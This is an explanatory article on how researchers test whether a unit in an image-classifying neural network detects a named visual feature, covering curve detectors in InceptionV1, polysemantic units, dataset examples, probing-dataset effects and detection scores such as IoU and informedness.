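# Testing whether a neural network detects a named visual feature

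## What it means for a network to detect a visual feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, with labels such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. Training compares only the final scores with the labels and does not specify what the steps in between should compute. Researchers who examine those steps report that particular parts of a network respond to recognisable things, and they call these parts curve detectors, dog-head detectors or, in a medical network, detectors of fluid around the lung. Each name is a hypothesis about what makes that part of the network produce a large number.

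### From pixels to activations

Much of the close study of individual parts of neural networks has used InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. It is old and small by present standards, but its dimensions make a convenient example. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists them layer by layer. The input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Twenty-two layers of weights turn these into 1,000 scores, one for each category in a contest built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

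Most of these layers are convolutions. The first has 64 filters, and each filter is a small set of weights covering a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which makes 147 weights. To apply a filter, the network multiplies each value p in the patch by its weight w, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative:

activation = max(0, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₄₇p₁₄₇ + b)

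The network then shifts the filter two pixels along and repeats the sum with the same weights until it has covered the picture. Each filter produces a 112 by 112 grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the patch matched the pattern in the weights. 64 filters therefore produce 64 channels.

The next convolutions work on channels instead of pixels, so a filter there can combine an edge in one place with another edge beside it. Occasional pooling steps keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which halves the width and height of the grid. The output of layer 3b has 28 by 28 positions and 480 channels, while that of 4e has 14 by 14 positions and 832 channels. Each position in a later layer depends on a wider region of the picture, called its receptive field. Finally, the network averages each of the last 1,024 channels over its grid and computes the 1,000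 scores from those averages.

The word "neuron" has more than one meaning. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, uses it for one channel at one position, while other authors use it for the whole channel, since the same weights apply at every position. A neutral term is "unit", which means any part of a network that gives one number, called its activation, per image or per image position. A unit fires when its activation exceeds a threshold, which the experimenter has to state. Zero is a natural choice for the channels above. To get one number for a whole image, researchers usually take the largest activation on the grid or the average.

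A unit can be a single channel or a combination of channels, called a direction. At any one position, layer 3b gives 480 numbers, one per channel, which can be treated as coordinates in a 480-dimensional space. Each channel is an axis of that space, and a direction is any line through it. A direction's activation is a weighted sum of the channels' activations. For example, if a direction has weight 0.6 on one channel, 0.8 on another and zero on the rest, and those two channels have activations of 5 and 10, the direction's activation is 3 + 8 = 11. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, adding a channel that responds to black-and-white pictures to one that responds to mosaics gave a direction that responded most strongly to a black-and-white mosaic.

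Whether the axes deserve special attention is an empirical question. The 2017 article reported that random directions often looked interpretable too, though less often than single channels. Later work with sparse autoencoders strengthened the case for directions. These models rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used them to find additional curve detectors that inspecting channels one at a time would miss.

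The same terms apply to vision transformers, the design behind most leading vision models today. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested six of them in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). Five of the six divide an image into 196 square patches, and their layers produce a list of numbers for each patch. A unit is one entry in that list, or a direction across it.

### Three claims in one name

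Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, presented a family of channels in layer 3b of InceptionV1 as curve detectors. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. When one of these units fires strongly, the picture reliably contains a curve at the expected angle, but a sceptic can accept that and still reject the name. In a longer article that year, members of the same group therefore split the name into several claims, three of which concern the single unit: causality, generality and purity.

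Causality is the claim that the unit responds to the named concept, here the curve, rather than to something that tends to accompany curves. Suppose a dog barks whenever a visitor comes to the door. Visitors ring the bell, so the dog may be barking at the bell. Observing more ordinary visits adds little, because the bell and the visitor nearly always occur together. A visitor who knocks, or a bell rung with nobody outside, would help separate the two explanations. The bell is a confound, a property that occurs together with the concept in the data and could explain the response instead. Confounds are common in photographs. Dogs have fur, for example, and Olah and colleagues grant that a unit for fur texture and a unit for dog bodies could have highly correlated activations while responding to different things.

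Generality is the claim that the unit responds to many kinds of curves: wide and tight ones, dark and light ones, thin outlines and the edges of solid shapes. A unit that fired only for the rim of a white plate might well pass the test of causality, but "curve detector" would be too broad a name for it. The variety required depends on how the claim is worded. No single member of the 3b family fires for curves in every orientation, so the family as a whole can be said to detect curves, while each member detects only curves facing a particular way. Olah and colleagues also don't use the name for units that respond to circles, spirals or S-shapes, which contain curves, or for units that respond to straight lines or sharp corners.

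Purity is the claim that little other than the named feature drives the unit. A response to a second, unrelated kind of stimulus counts against purity, but weak responses to near misses, such as a flattened arc, do not. The standard example of failure is channel 55 of layer 4e (4e:55) in the same network. *Feature Visualization* showed this unit with the technique in its title, in which an optimisation procedure alters an image step by step until the unit fires as strongly as possible. When the procedure also rewarded variety among the images, it produced cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues describe 4e:55 as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The optimised images contain recognisable eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the unit is not just detecting a subtle shape they all share.

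A unit like this, which fires for several unrelated concepts, is polysemantic. Cat faces do cause 4e:55 to fire, so a researcher who saw only its cat pictures could run a good experiment on cats and still give the unit a false name. A unit that fires for varied images of a single concept is not polysemantic. For example, another InceptionV1 unit fires for dog heads whether they face left or right, and the network computes the two orientations along separate pathways before joining them.

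Olah and colleagues' explanation of why a network would mix cats with cars starts in layer 4c, where they found a channel that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several channels that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. It lets the network represent more concepts than it has channels, and later layers can still tell whether a car or a dog was present as long as the two seldom appear in the same place. This is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, n, even though only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another.

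Polysemantic units make a network much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Researchers are still working on the problem. *DUNE* (2026) splits a polysemantic unit into several subunits according to which earlier units drive it on different images, and the subunits' activations add up exactly to the original unit's.

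### Encoding, detecting and using

Casual writing often confuses detection with two other claims. One is that a layer encodes the concept, which means that someone could use all the layer's activations to work out whether the concept was in the picture, usually by training a small classifier on them. This is a much weaker claim than detection. A powerful enough classifier could identify the concept even from the raw pixels, so the result is meaningful only if the classifier is simple. The information may also be spread across hundreds of channels that look meaningless individually, so no single channel has to fire for the concept.

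A network uses a concept, as well as detecting it, if changing the activation of the relevant unit would change the network's answers. A unit could respond perfectly to curves but have little effect on those answers, because later layers give it almost no weight or because other units supply the same information. An experimenter can test detection by changing the picture and recording the unit's activation, but testing use requires changing the activation itself and recording the network's answer.

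An older dispute concerns this difference. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recount that Zhou and colleagues claimed in 2015 that the object detectors they had found play an important role in identifying those objects. Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that the units most selective for one category were not especially important to their networks' performance, and warned that methods built on highly selective units may mislead. The groups measured selectivity in different ways, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Even if Morcos and colleagues were right about every network, the selective units would still respond to the same inputs, but finding that a unit detects lamps would not show how the network recognises them.

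Definitions also differ on whether the network must use a feature. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a function that turns the input into a number, and a meaningful feature as one that responds to a property of the input that a person can put into words. Neither definition requires the feature to affect later parts of the network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that raising or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with its concept. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of a unit and still disagree about whether it is a curve feature.

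### Where the tests come from

Neuroscientists faced this problem first, and have long recorded from single cells in the visual system while presenting different images. According to Gale and colleagues, cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond selectively to simple stimuli, while cells in later areas respond selectively to high-level content. When they wrote, researchers still disagreed about whether there are "grandmother cells", each of which stands for one whole object. Artificial networks remove many of the practical obstacles because a researcher can record every unit's response to every training image.

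Olah and colleagues took over the neuroscientists' methods and added some that only an artificial network allows. They gave seven arguments that the units in 3b detect curves:

1. feature visualisation
2. dataset examples
3. synthetic examples
4. joint tuning
5. feature implementation
6. feature use
7. handwritten circuits

Dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves are classic methods of visual neuroscience. Feature implementation, feature use and handwritten circuits depend on reading the network's weights, which has no easy counterpart in a brain. None of the seven methods is specific to curves, and the group recommends them as a general toolkit. Each supports some of the claims above more than others. Synthetic examples mostly test generality, for instance, and only feature use examines what later layers do with the signal. The group acknowledges that even all seven together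 cannot fully rule out some rare second kind of picture that also makes a curve unit fire.

### The disagreement

Based on thousands of hours spent studying individual units, Olah and colleagues claim that the typical unit is understandable, and that when a single unit is not, some other direction in the layer is. They call this claim speculative and offer it for others to challenge. Their most detailed evidence covers a few families of units in one network. They also have evidence that the same families recur in other networks, but they describe it as anecdotal.

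Some sceptics argue that networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns too faint for people to see. Others accept that interpretable units exist but argue that they matter less than the uninterpretable ones. Still others argue that researchers have misread units that looked interpretable. Gale and colleagues argue this about units that looked like object detectors. The most selective units they examined missed many pictures of the object they seemed to detect, fired for many pictures without it, or both. They conclude that convolutional classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, the layers between input and output.

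That conclusion only partly answers the curve work. A curve is a simple shape detected in an early layer, whereas Gale and colleagues tested for whole object categories, mostly in late layers. They also required a good detector to respond to most instances of the object and to nothing else, while the first argument for a curve unit concerns the pictures that make it fire strongly. Both sides could be right about the units they studied. They conflict over features between curves and whole objects, such as dog heads, where "detects dog heads" and "detects a texture that goes with dog heads" predict nearly the same responses to ordinary photographs.

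People can still misread what a network detects when they study directions instead of channels. Colin and colleagues treat each direction from a sparse autoencoder as corresponding to a single concept, which is a claim of purity. They showed people an optimised image for a direction, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it fires. Some participants then clicked where they expected it to fire in a new photograph, while others described what it represents and rated their confidence. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Of the six models, participants were most confident on average about directions from DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels, with a rating of 3.68 out of 5. But DINOv2 came last on the clicking task, scoring 71 against 86 for a classifier of the same size class trained on labels, and last on how closely people's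 descriptions agreed.

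## Looking at the images that activate a unit

The participants who were so confident about DINOv2's directions based their impressions partly on photographs that strongly activate each direction. These photographs, called dataset examples, are easy to find and show how a unit responds to real pictures, so they are often the first evidence for the unit's name.

### Retrieving and naming the images

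To find the images that most activate a unit, an experimenter runs a collection of images, called the probing dataset, through the network and records the unit's activation at every position in every image. The experimenter then ranks the images by a single number for each, such as its maximum or average activation. The maximum favours images with one very good match somewhere, while the average favours images in which weaker matches cover most of the picture. The experimenter keeps the highest-ranked images, crops each one to the receptive field of the position where the unit fired most strongly, and looks for what the crops have in common. Without cropping, a unit that fires for a wheel in the corner of a photograph could easily be mistaken for a street detector.

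Even the receptive field can include a lot that has no effect on the unit. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou and colleagues covered parts of images to find which regions mattered. They ran 200,000 images through the network and kept the ones that activated each unit most strongly. They made about 5,000 copies of each, hid a different part in each copy, and recorded how much the activation changed. Then they aligned the resulting maps on the point of strongest activation and combined them to estimate which region the unit responds to.

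Software now often names the feature that activates a unit. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranked 50,000 images by a unit's average activation, showed the top 20, with heatmaps, to a model that handles both pictures and text, and asked it whether a single visual feature explained all 20. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead gives a language model written captions of image patches, each with an activation on a scale from 0 to 10. In one example from a set of bird photographs, a patch of sky and a leaf scored 6, grass scored 5 and feathers scored 3, so a list of only the strongest patches would have left out the feathers.

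People can learn something about a unit from the images that activate it most. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on 767 units from nine networks. Participants saw the nine images that activate a unit most and the nine that activate it least, then picked which of two further images activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the two further images also came from the extremes of the unit's activation range.

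### Weaker responses

Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme images. Accuracy fell sharply even when they drew the test images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th. The harder test would be unfair if strong and moderate activations formed separate clusters, since the reference images could then show one kind of response and the test images another. They checked and found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. They also found that the units people understood best in the easy test were not necessarily understandable in the harder ones. Top images that clearly fit a name are therefore a poor guide to whether the name holds for weaker activations.

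But a smooth distribution doesn't guarantee that the images stay alike. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a unit in a late layer of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, that fires most strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. Its top images would support the name "snow detector" but wouldn't show that it also responds to dog-like animals. Another unit in that layer fires for different kinds of birds at different strengths, so a name based on its top images would probably be too narrow.

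When a dataset contains few examples of a concept, even a perfect detector's ranking will soon move on to images of something else. In a set of 50,000 images with 50 of each kind, a detector of one kind would run out of examples after the top 0.1%. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a way of naming units automatically, found that the names fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but that images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different concepts. The researchers had somewhat expected this because they had so few images of each concept. To tell whether a unit also responds to a second concept or has just run out of examples of the first, an experimenter needs to know how strongly it fires for the other images, as well as where they rank.

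La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for the label that best fitted each range. In the last layer of ResNet18, 93% of the units they sampled had only a vague label for the lowest range, such as "black or blue or grey". Untrained networks produced the same kind of label, so the weakest activations may not reflect any specific concept. Labels became more specific in the higher ranges, changing from general ones such as "sky" or "building" to particular objects.

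La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic across the full range of activations. Mu and Andreas had earlier found 31% when they considered only the highest activations. The 85% figure depends on a strict rule that counts a unit as polysemantic if it has even one unrelated label in any range, and the researchers call their judgements subjective. Still, the gap suggests that looking only at the top images makes units seem less polysemantic than they are.

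### Labelling one unit's images by hand

Members of Olah's group studied one curve unit, 3b:379, across its whole range of activations for their longer 2020 article. The unit fires in about 11% of cases. Its average activation is around −200 before the network replaces negative values with zero. When the unit does fire, stronger activations are exponentially rarer.

The group first sorted randomly chosen images by activation, including negative values. The strongest activations came from curves at the unit's preferred angle, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise flawed. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and pictures without arcs. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle, so these curves suppress the unit, which the top images alone could not have shown.

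One author then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The group had drawn a fixed number at random from each band of activation, with bands 100 wide, so strong firings were far more common in the sample than in ImageNet. The author used four categories:

- **Curve:** a curve close to the preferred angle that crosses most of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar curve with at least one serious defect, such as a corner in the arc.
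- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.
- **Unrelated:** no curve.

The categories separated well by activation, and strong activation reliably indicated a curve. But the unit also fired for many images that the author had labelled as unrelated. When the group examined what had activated the unit in those images, they found faint curves in many of them. The author had struggled to judge faint curves because looking at hundreds of curves in a row produces after-images. The group concluded that the unit is better than a person at spotting curves in such cases. This is plausible, but the second look was not blind, because the group already knew that the unit had fired for those images. It would have been fairer to have a new labeller judge the disputed images mixed with images that did not activate the unit.

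The missed curves are a bigger problem. When the group adjusted the sample to match how often each activation level occurs in ImageNet, strong activations almost disappeared from the chart. The unit fired weakly or not at all on most of the images labelled as curves. Any threshold high enough to select clear curves would therefore give the unit a low hit rate, meaning that it would fire on only a small share of the images that contain curves.

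The group attributes this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and left out the usual accuracy curve for this reason. For example, suppose the labeller mistakes 2% of the silent images for curves. Silent images make up 89% of all cases, so these mistakes would be about 1.8% of all cases. If strong firings on real curves made up 0.1%, the mistakes would outnumber them 18 to 1. This arithmetic shows only that labelling errors could explain the result. To find out whether they do, someone would have to relabel the supposed curves among the silent images.

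### Weighting by activation

The group also questioned whether frequency is the right measure, since a unit that barely fires may have little effect on the rest of the network. They proposed weighting each activation level by its contribution to the unit's expected activation, which is its average over all cases:

contribution of level a = a × p(a)

p(a) is the share of cases with activation a. For example, an activation of 10 in 5% of cases contributes 0.5, as does an activation of 500 in 0.1% of cases. Cases where the unit doesn't activate contribute nothing. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's activation. The group calls the measure conservative and suggests that the rest comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that make the unit misfire.

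Weighting each firing by its activation reflects its effect on the next layer, which multiplies the activation by a fixed weight. An activation of 200 therefore adds twice as much to the sum there as an activation of 100. A few extreme images also don't dominate the measure. If the firings follow an exponential distribution, those more than k times as strong as the average firing supply a share (1 + k)e⁻ᵏ of the total. With k = 3, the strongest 5% of firings supply about 20% of the total.

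Oikarinen and Weng measured the importance of different activations more directly. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each image. On average, the effects were distributed as follows:

| Images, ranked by the channel's activation | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
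| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 10% of images account for 15% of the effect in the first group of layers after the initial convolution, and 39% in the last group. If every image mattered equally, they would account for 10%. Strong activations therefore matter more, as the weighting assumes, especially in later layers, but most of the effect comes from outside the top 10%. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) also reports that masking the highest activations changed predictions about as much as masking lower ranges did.

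These results support looking beyond the top images, but they don't show that a × p(a) is the right weight for 3b:379, which neither study tested. Also, a curve that doesn't activate the unit adds nothing to the measure, so a unit that missed nine curves out of ten could still score 55%. The measure is a fair estimate of how much of the unit's output comes from curves, but it can't show that the unit detects most of them. The group has only partly explained the other 45% of the output.

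### Clocks and curves

Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks. Clocks are a confound because nearly all of them have a curved rim, and a researcher who saw only these images might call the unit a clock detector.

The group used attribution to separate the two explanations. Before the network removes negative values, a unit in 3b computes the same kind of weighted sum as a first-layer filter, but it uses activations from the previous layer, 3a, instead of pixel values. On a given image, each 3a unit contributes its activation multiplied by its weight. Suppose that, on a clock photograph, a curve unit has an activation of 50 and a weight of 2, while a texture unit has an activation of 80 and a weight of 0.1. The curve unit contributes 100 and the texture unit only 8. Because a real list has hundreds of entries, the group visualised it by optimising an image to activate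 the 3a units according to the size of their contributions, including those that had suppressed 3b:379 as well as those that had excited it. The results showed curves, and the group concluded that the curves in the photographs were what activated the unit.

This is better evidence than the photographs alone because it follows the network's computation, but it goes back only one layer. If researchers had misunderstood the curve units in 3a, they would carry the mistake forward to 3b. The sum is also an approximation. Olah and colleagues note that curve units receive their input through a narrow intermediate step, and that combining its weights with the later ones ignores one operation that sets negative values to zero. The group also drew curves without any clock, which is a more direct check.

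### Changing the probing dataset

The examples that most strongly activate a unit depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for units in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. With questions from the website Quora, unit 221 appeared to detect questions about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples described historical events and began with dates. With sentences from novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

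To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a unit, the top sentences for a random direction, or randomly selected sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random selections. Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

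Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to come from the same small cluster and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the cluster at the far end changes with the dataset. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit stands for that theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested only text and left images to future work.

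Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) give similar evidence for vision in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They took a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes and named its units with an automatic procedure that compares where a unit fires with labelled regions of the images. They did this once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Of the 123 units that received a name from both, 60 had very different names according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix. For example, unit 239 was named a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

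Only 7 of the 69 units passed the procedure's threshold for both concepts, so polysemanticity would explain few of these cases. Differences between the datasets probably account for many of the others. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Bedroom images in Pascal tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. The procedure can also choose only from the labels it has, so a unit that responds to something without a label receives the closest available one. The unit is the same in both tests, and a broader description might cover both sets of images.

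Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. The two recommendations are compatible, because a study can start with images like the training data to see what the unit responds to in normal use, then use different images to check whether the unit's name depends on the first dataset.

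### A protocol for dataset examples

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by planning the comparison in advance:

1. Choose one probing dataset that resembles the training data and a second from a different source. Check that both contain enough images with and without the concept.
2. Record the unit's activation on every image or crop, and state how you reduced each grid to one number.
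3. Use the top images from the first dataset to propose a name, and write down what counts as an example, a near miss and an unrelated image.
4. Draw new images at random from every band of activation, including zero. Record how common each band is in the full dataset.
5. Shuffle the images and give them to at least two labellers who can't see the activations or heatmaps. Have them settle disagreements before anyone reveals the activations.
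6. Report the labels for each band, then weight them by frequency and, separately, by activation. Count the examples that left the unit silent.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 on the second dataset without changing the name or the definitions.

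## Scoring a unit against labelled images

When people have labelled every image in a set for a concept, an experimenter can count how often the labels agree with the unit's activations. The count includes images that don't activate the unit, so it also shows how often the unit misses the concept. Researchers have turned such counts into more than a dozen scores, and a unit can score very well on one and poorly on another.

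### One table and its scores

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images contain the concept, and that the unit fires on 90 of them and on 495 of the others:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 90 (hits) | 495 (false alarms) | 585 |
| Unit silent | 10 (misses) | 9,405 (correct silences) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The common scores all follow from these four counts:

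| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits / images with the concept | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms / images without the concept | 0.05 |
| Informedness | hit rate − false-alarm rate | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | hits / images on which the unit fires | 0.154 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.151 |
| F1-score | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.263 |
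| Accuracy | (hits + correct silences) / all images | 0.9495 |
| AUC | chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it | 0.925 |
| Correlation | see below | 0.360 |

An informedness of 0.85 suggests a good detector, while a positive predictive value of 0.154 means that about five firings in six are mistakes. Both figures are correct. They differ because the concept is rare: there are 99 images without it for every image with it, so even a false-alarm rate of 5% produces far more false alarms than hits. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and s the share of images that contain the concept, then

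positive predictive value = hs / (hs + f(1 − s))

With s = 0.01, the positive predictive value is 0.154. With the same two rates, it would be 0.947 in a test set where half the images contain the concept. A positive predictive value from a balanced test set therefore does not indicate how the unit behaves on ordinary images.

AUC (the area under a curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate) compares pairs of images. Pick one image with the concept and one without. In 85.5% of such pairs, the unit fires only on the image with the concept. In another 14% it fires on both or on neither, and each of these ties counts as half, which brings the total to 92.5%. Researchers normally use the exact activations here, which settles most of the ties. They do the same for correlation. If a is the activation on an image, and c is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, then

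correlation = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

The value of 0.360 comes from setting a to 1 when the unit fires and 0 when it doesn't.

The table doesn't record how strongly the unit fires. If 60 of the 90 hits were stronger than all 495 false alarms, the 60 images that produced the strongest responses would all contain the concept, and someone who looked only at those would think the unit was a perfect detector. An experimenter could raise the threshold until the unit fired on just those 60 images. The hit rate would drop to 0.60 and the false-alarm rate to zero, so informedness would fall from 0.85 to 0.60 while IoU would rise from 0.151 to 0.60. Which threshold is better depends on which score is used, so experimenters have to state how they chose the threshold.

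Papers in this literature use "precision" and "recall" in two opposite ways. Gale and colleagues treat the label as the truth and the unit as a guess about it, so their precision is the positive predictive value and their recall is the hit rate, as in most of machine learning. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat the unit's firing as the truth and the concept as a prediction of it, which swaps the two terms. They call the choice arbitrary and note that earlier papers disagree about it. The unit in the table has a precision of 0.154 in the first sense and 0.90 in the second.

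### Network Dissection

Labels for whole images don't show which part of the picture made the unit fire. A unit that fires on the road surface in photographs of cars could get a high score for cars. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) therefore counted pixels instead of images. Its data set, Broden, merges five collections and covers more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. Most of the images have a label on every pixel, but scenes and textures are labelled only for the whole image.

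The method scores a unit as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Set the threshold so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and the pixels that are either. Add up each count over the data set, then divide the first by the second to get the IoU.
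5. Call the unit a detector if its highest IoU exceeds 0.04, and name it after that concept.

How difficult it is to reach the cut-off of 0.04 depends on the size of the concept. Suppose the unit's marked pixels make up 0.5% of all pixels. If the concept also covers 0.5%, the unit passes when only 7.7% of its marked pixels lie on the concept, which is 15 times the share expected by chance. If the concept covers 10%, 81% of the marked pixels must lie on it. If the concept covers more than 12.5%, the unit can't pass even if all its marked pixels lie on the concept.

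Bau and colleagues wanted to compare whole networks, and the exact cut-off matters less for that purpose. They report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors in every network but left the networks' ranking stable. A stable ranking doesn't justify calling a particular unit with an IoU of 0.05 a lamp detector in the ordinary sense.

Human raters also checked the automatic names for units in a version of AlexNet, an influential 2012 classifier, trained to recognise scenes. They saw 15 images with the regions that most activated a unit highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer, raters had accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic names, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37%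 and 82%, because Broden has few names for the simple patterns that early units respond to. The automatic name for one fourth-layer unit, which people had described as a window detector, was "chequered". Because raters saw only the most activating regions, the check tested positive predictive value but not the hit rate.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single channels match concepts better than random directions do. They took the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and rotated the axes at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a network that reverses it in the next step gives exactly the same answers. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, also concludes that single units are significantly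 more interpretable than an arbitrary set of axes. This is good evidence that channels differ from random directions, at least for concepts on Broden's list. It doesn't show that channels are more interpretable than directions a researcher has searched for, such as those of a sparse autoencoder.

### Gale and colleagues' test of object detectors

Zhou and colleagues covered up parts of images to find what drives a unit. To label a unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and asked people what the critical regions showed. If more than 75% showed the same thing, they counted the unit as an object detector. For example, a unit with lamps in 50 of its 60 images would score 83% and count as a lamp detector.

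Gale and colleagues set out to discover how such units perform on all images. They ran the roughly 1.3 million training photographs of ImageNet through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Then they recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers and compared several measures of how selective each unit was for one of the 1,000 categories:

- **Top-60 share:** the largest share of the 60 most activating images that comes from one category, an approximation of Zhou and colleagues' rule.
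- **Localist selectivity:** whether every image in a category activates the unit more than any image outside it.
- **Hit rate without false alarms:** the share of a category's images that activate the unit more than any image from another category does. A second version allows 5% of the firings to be false alarms.
- **Maximum informedness:** the highest informedness over all categories and thresholds, along with the hit rate and false-alarm rate at that point.
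- **Class-conditional mean activation selectivity:** a comparison of average activations, which Morcos and colleagues had used when they questioned the importance of selective units.

They also asked people to interpret optimised images. The formula for the last measure in the list is

selectivity = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

where μ_A is the unit's average activation on images in category A, and μ_other is its average on all other images. The category is the one with the highest average.

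Results differed greatly between measures. Gale and colleagues found that the top-60 share and the selectivity of average activations were misleadingly high, because even the most selective units had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both. No unit came close to being as selective as the "grandmother cells" that some of the same researchers had found in recurrent networks trained to remember lists of words. Every example of a particular letter or word activated such a unit more than anything else did.

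The first two measures can give a high score to a unit that misses most images of its concept. The 721,536 images come to about 722 per category, so 60 images are only 8% of an average category. A unit could therefore have a perfect top-60 share and still not respond to more than 90% of the images in its category. Selectivity depends only on the ratio between the two averages, so a unit that rarely fires can also score high. If activation is again 1 when a unit fires and 0 when it doesn't, the unit in the first table averages 0.90 on images with the concept and 0.05 on the rest, which gives a selectivity of 0.85 / 0.95, or 0.89. A unit that fires on just one of the 100 images with the concept, and on five of the 9,900 without it, would score slightly higher, at 0.90.

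For an average category, a false-alarm rate of 5% amounts to about 36,000 images, so even if the unit fired on all 722 images in the category, only 2% of its firings would be correct. Part of this comes from the choice of threshold, because informedness often peaks at a low threshold that lets in many false alarms. To address this, Gale and colleagues also measured hit rates at thresholds that allow few or no false alarms. Their use of correctly classified images probably raised the units' scores, because it removed photographs in which the network had failed to recognise the object.

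Gale and colleagues then examined a few units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, in versions trained on objects or on scenes. These units also had low hit rates and high false-alarm rates. They therefore conclude that convolutional classifiers in general, like AlexNet, have no object detectors among their hidden units.

### Testing the right concept

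A unit can get a poor score because it is a poor detector or because the experimenter tested it for the wrong thing. The measures above compare hidden units with the network's output categories, but there is no strong reason for intermediate steps to use the same categories. ImageNet divides dogs by breed. Suppose that its 1,000 categories all had the same number of images, that 100 of them were dog breeds, and that a unit detected dogs perfectly. If an experimenter scored the unit as a detector of one breed, its hit rate would be 100%, but it would also fire on the other 99 breeds, giving a false-alarm rate of 9.9% and a positive predictive value of 1%. A perfect wheel detector would also score poorly as a car detector, because it would miss every car with its wheels out of view and fire for bicycles.

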